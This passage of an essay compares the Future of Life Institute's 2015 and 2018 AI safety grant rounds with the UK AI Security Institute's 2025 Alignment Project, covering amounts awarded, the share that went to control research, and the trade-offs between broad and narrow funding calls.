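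The comparison below uses figures from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The 2018 amount for value learning and control is an estimate based on the titles and descriptions of four projects, led by Marcus Hutter, Owain Evans, Dorsa Sadigh and Stefano Ermon.

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $100–105 million | $47 million |
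| Money awarded | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Share of applicants funded | about 12% | about 6% |
| Average award | $181,000 | $200,000 |
| Value learning and control | $1.27 million (19%) | $0.85 million (43%) |

The narrower round more than doubled the share for value learning and control, but the broad round gave them about $420,000 more because it had over three times as much money. If breadth helped FLI attract Musk's gift or Open Philanthropy's contribution, comparing shares makes breadth look worse for control than it was. There is no direct evidence that either funder would have given less to a narrower programme, though both had welcomed a wide range of research.

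In the second round, FLI restricted the kind of AI that people could study but still accepted social scientists. It expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and related technical fields and 30% to economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach. Allan Dafoe received $276,000 for research on governing AI, and The Anh Han received $224,747 to study incentives for following safety agreements in a race to develop AI. Together they received a quarter of the money.

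Ermon won grants in both rounds. His 2015 project was on certified probability calculations for systems such as self-driving cars, while his 2018 project was on value alignment and inferring the goals of several agents at once. The broad call in 2015 may have drawn him, a mainstream researcher, towards the control problem, but he might have become interested in it anyway, and we can't tell which from the titles of two grants.

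The 2018 round did not use all of Musk's remaining money. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) confirms that both rounds were part of the original $10 million. If the first round used $5.5 million to $6 million of that, depending on how FLI combined his money with Open Philanthropy's grant, the two rounds account for $7.5 million to $8 million. FLI's lists of awards do not show what happened to the other $2 million to $2.5 million. Some of it may have paid for running the programme or for larger renewals, or Musk may not have paid the whole pledge.

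### One problem, many disciplines

The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with a narrower subject than FLI's first call. *The Alignment Project*, from the institute, states that the programme funds ways to reduce safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems. Its priorities include preventing systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that do not try. A study of unemployment or carmakers' liability would fall outside its scope.

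The project is still open to people who have never considered the subject. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and whether designers can influence its behaviour by choosing what it remembers. Their work is closer to David Parkes's 2015 project than to Webb's, because it uses economics to understand AI systems instead of studying their effect on the economy.

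FLI could have tried a similar design in 2015 by inviting economists and lawyers to work only on control. That would have kept much of the variety that Open Philanthropy wanted and excluded the projects least connected to the problem. The Alignment Project's success in attracting applicants shows that such a call can work now, but it is weak evidence that one would have worked in 2015, when FLI had less money and was recruiting from a far smaller field. The coalition behind the Alignment Project has £27 million, and AI Security Institute grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with computing resources also available.

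Narrow calls also attract plenty of weak proposals. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes a recent competition on corrigibility alone, which drew more than 100 applications for between $1,000 and $300,000. The grantmaker judged about 75% of them not promising, and found it hard to tell whether some of the others were very promising ideas or attempts to trick the funder. A narrow subject makes irrelevant work easier to reject, but reviewers still have to recognise good research on an unsolved problem.
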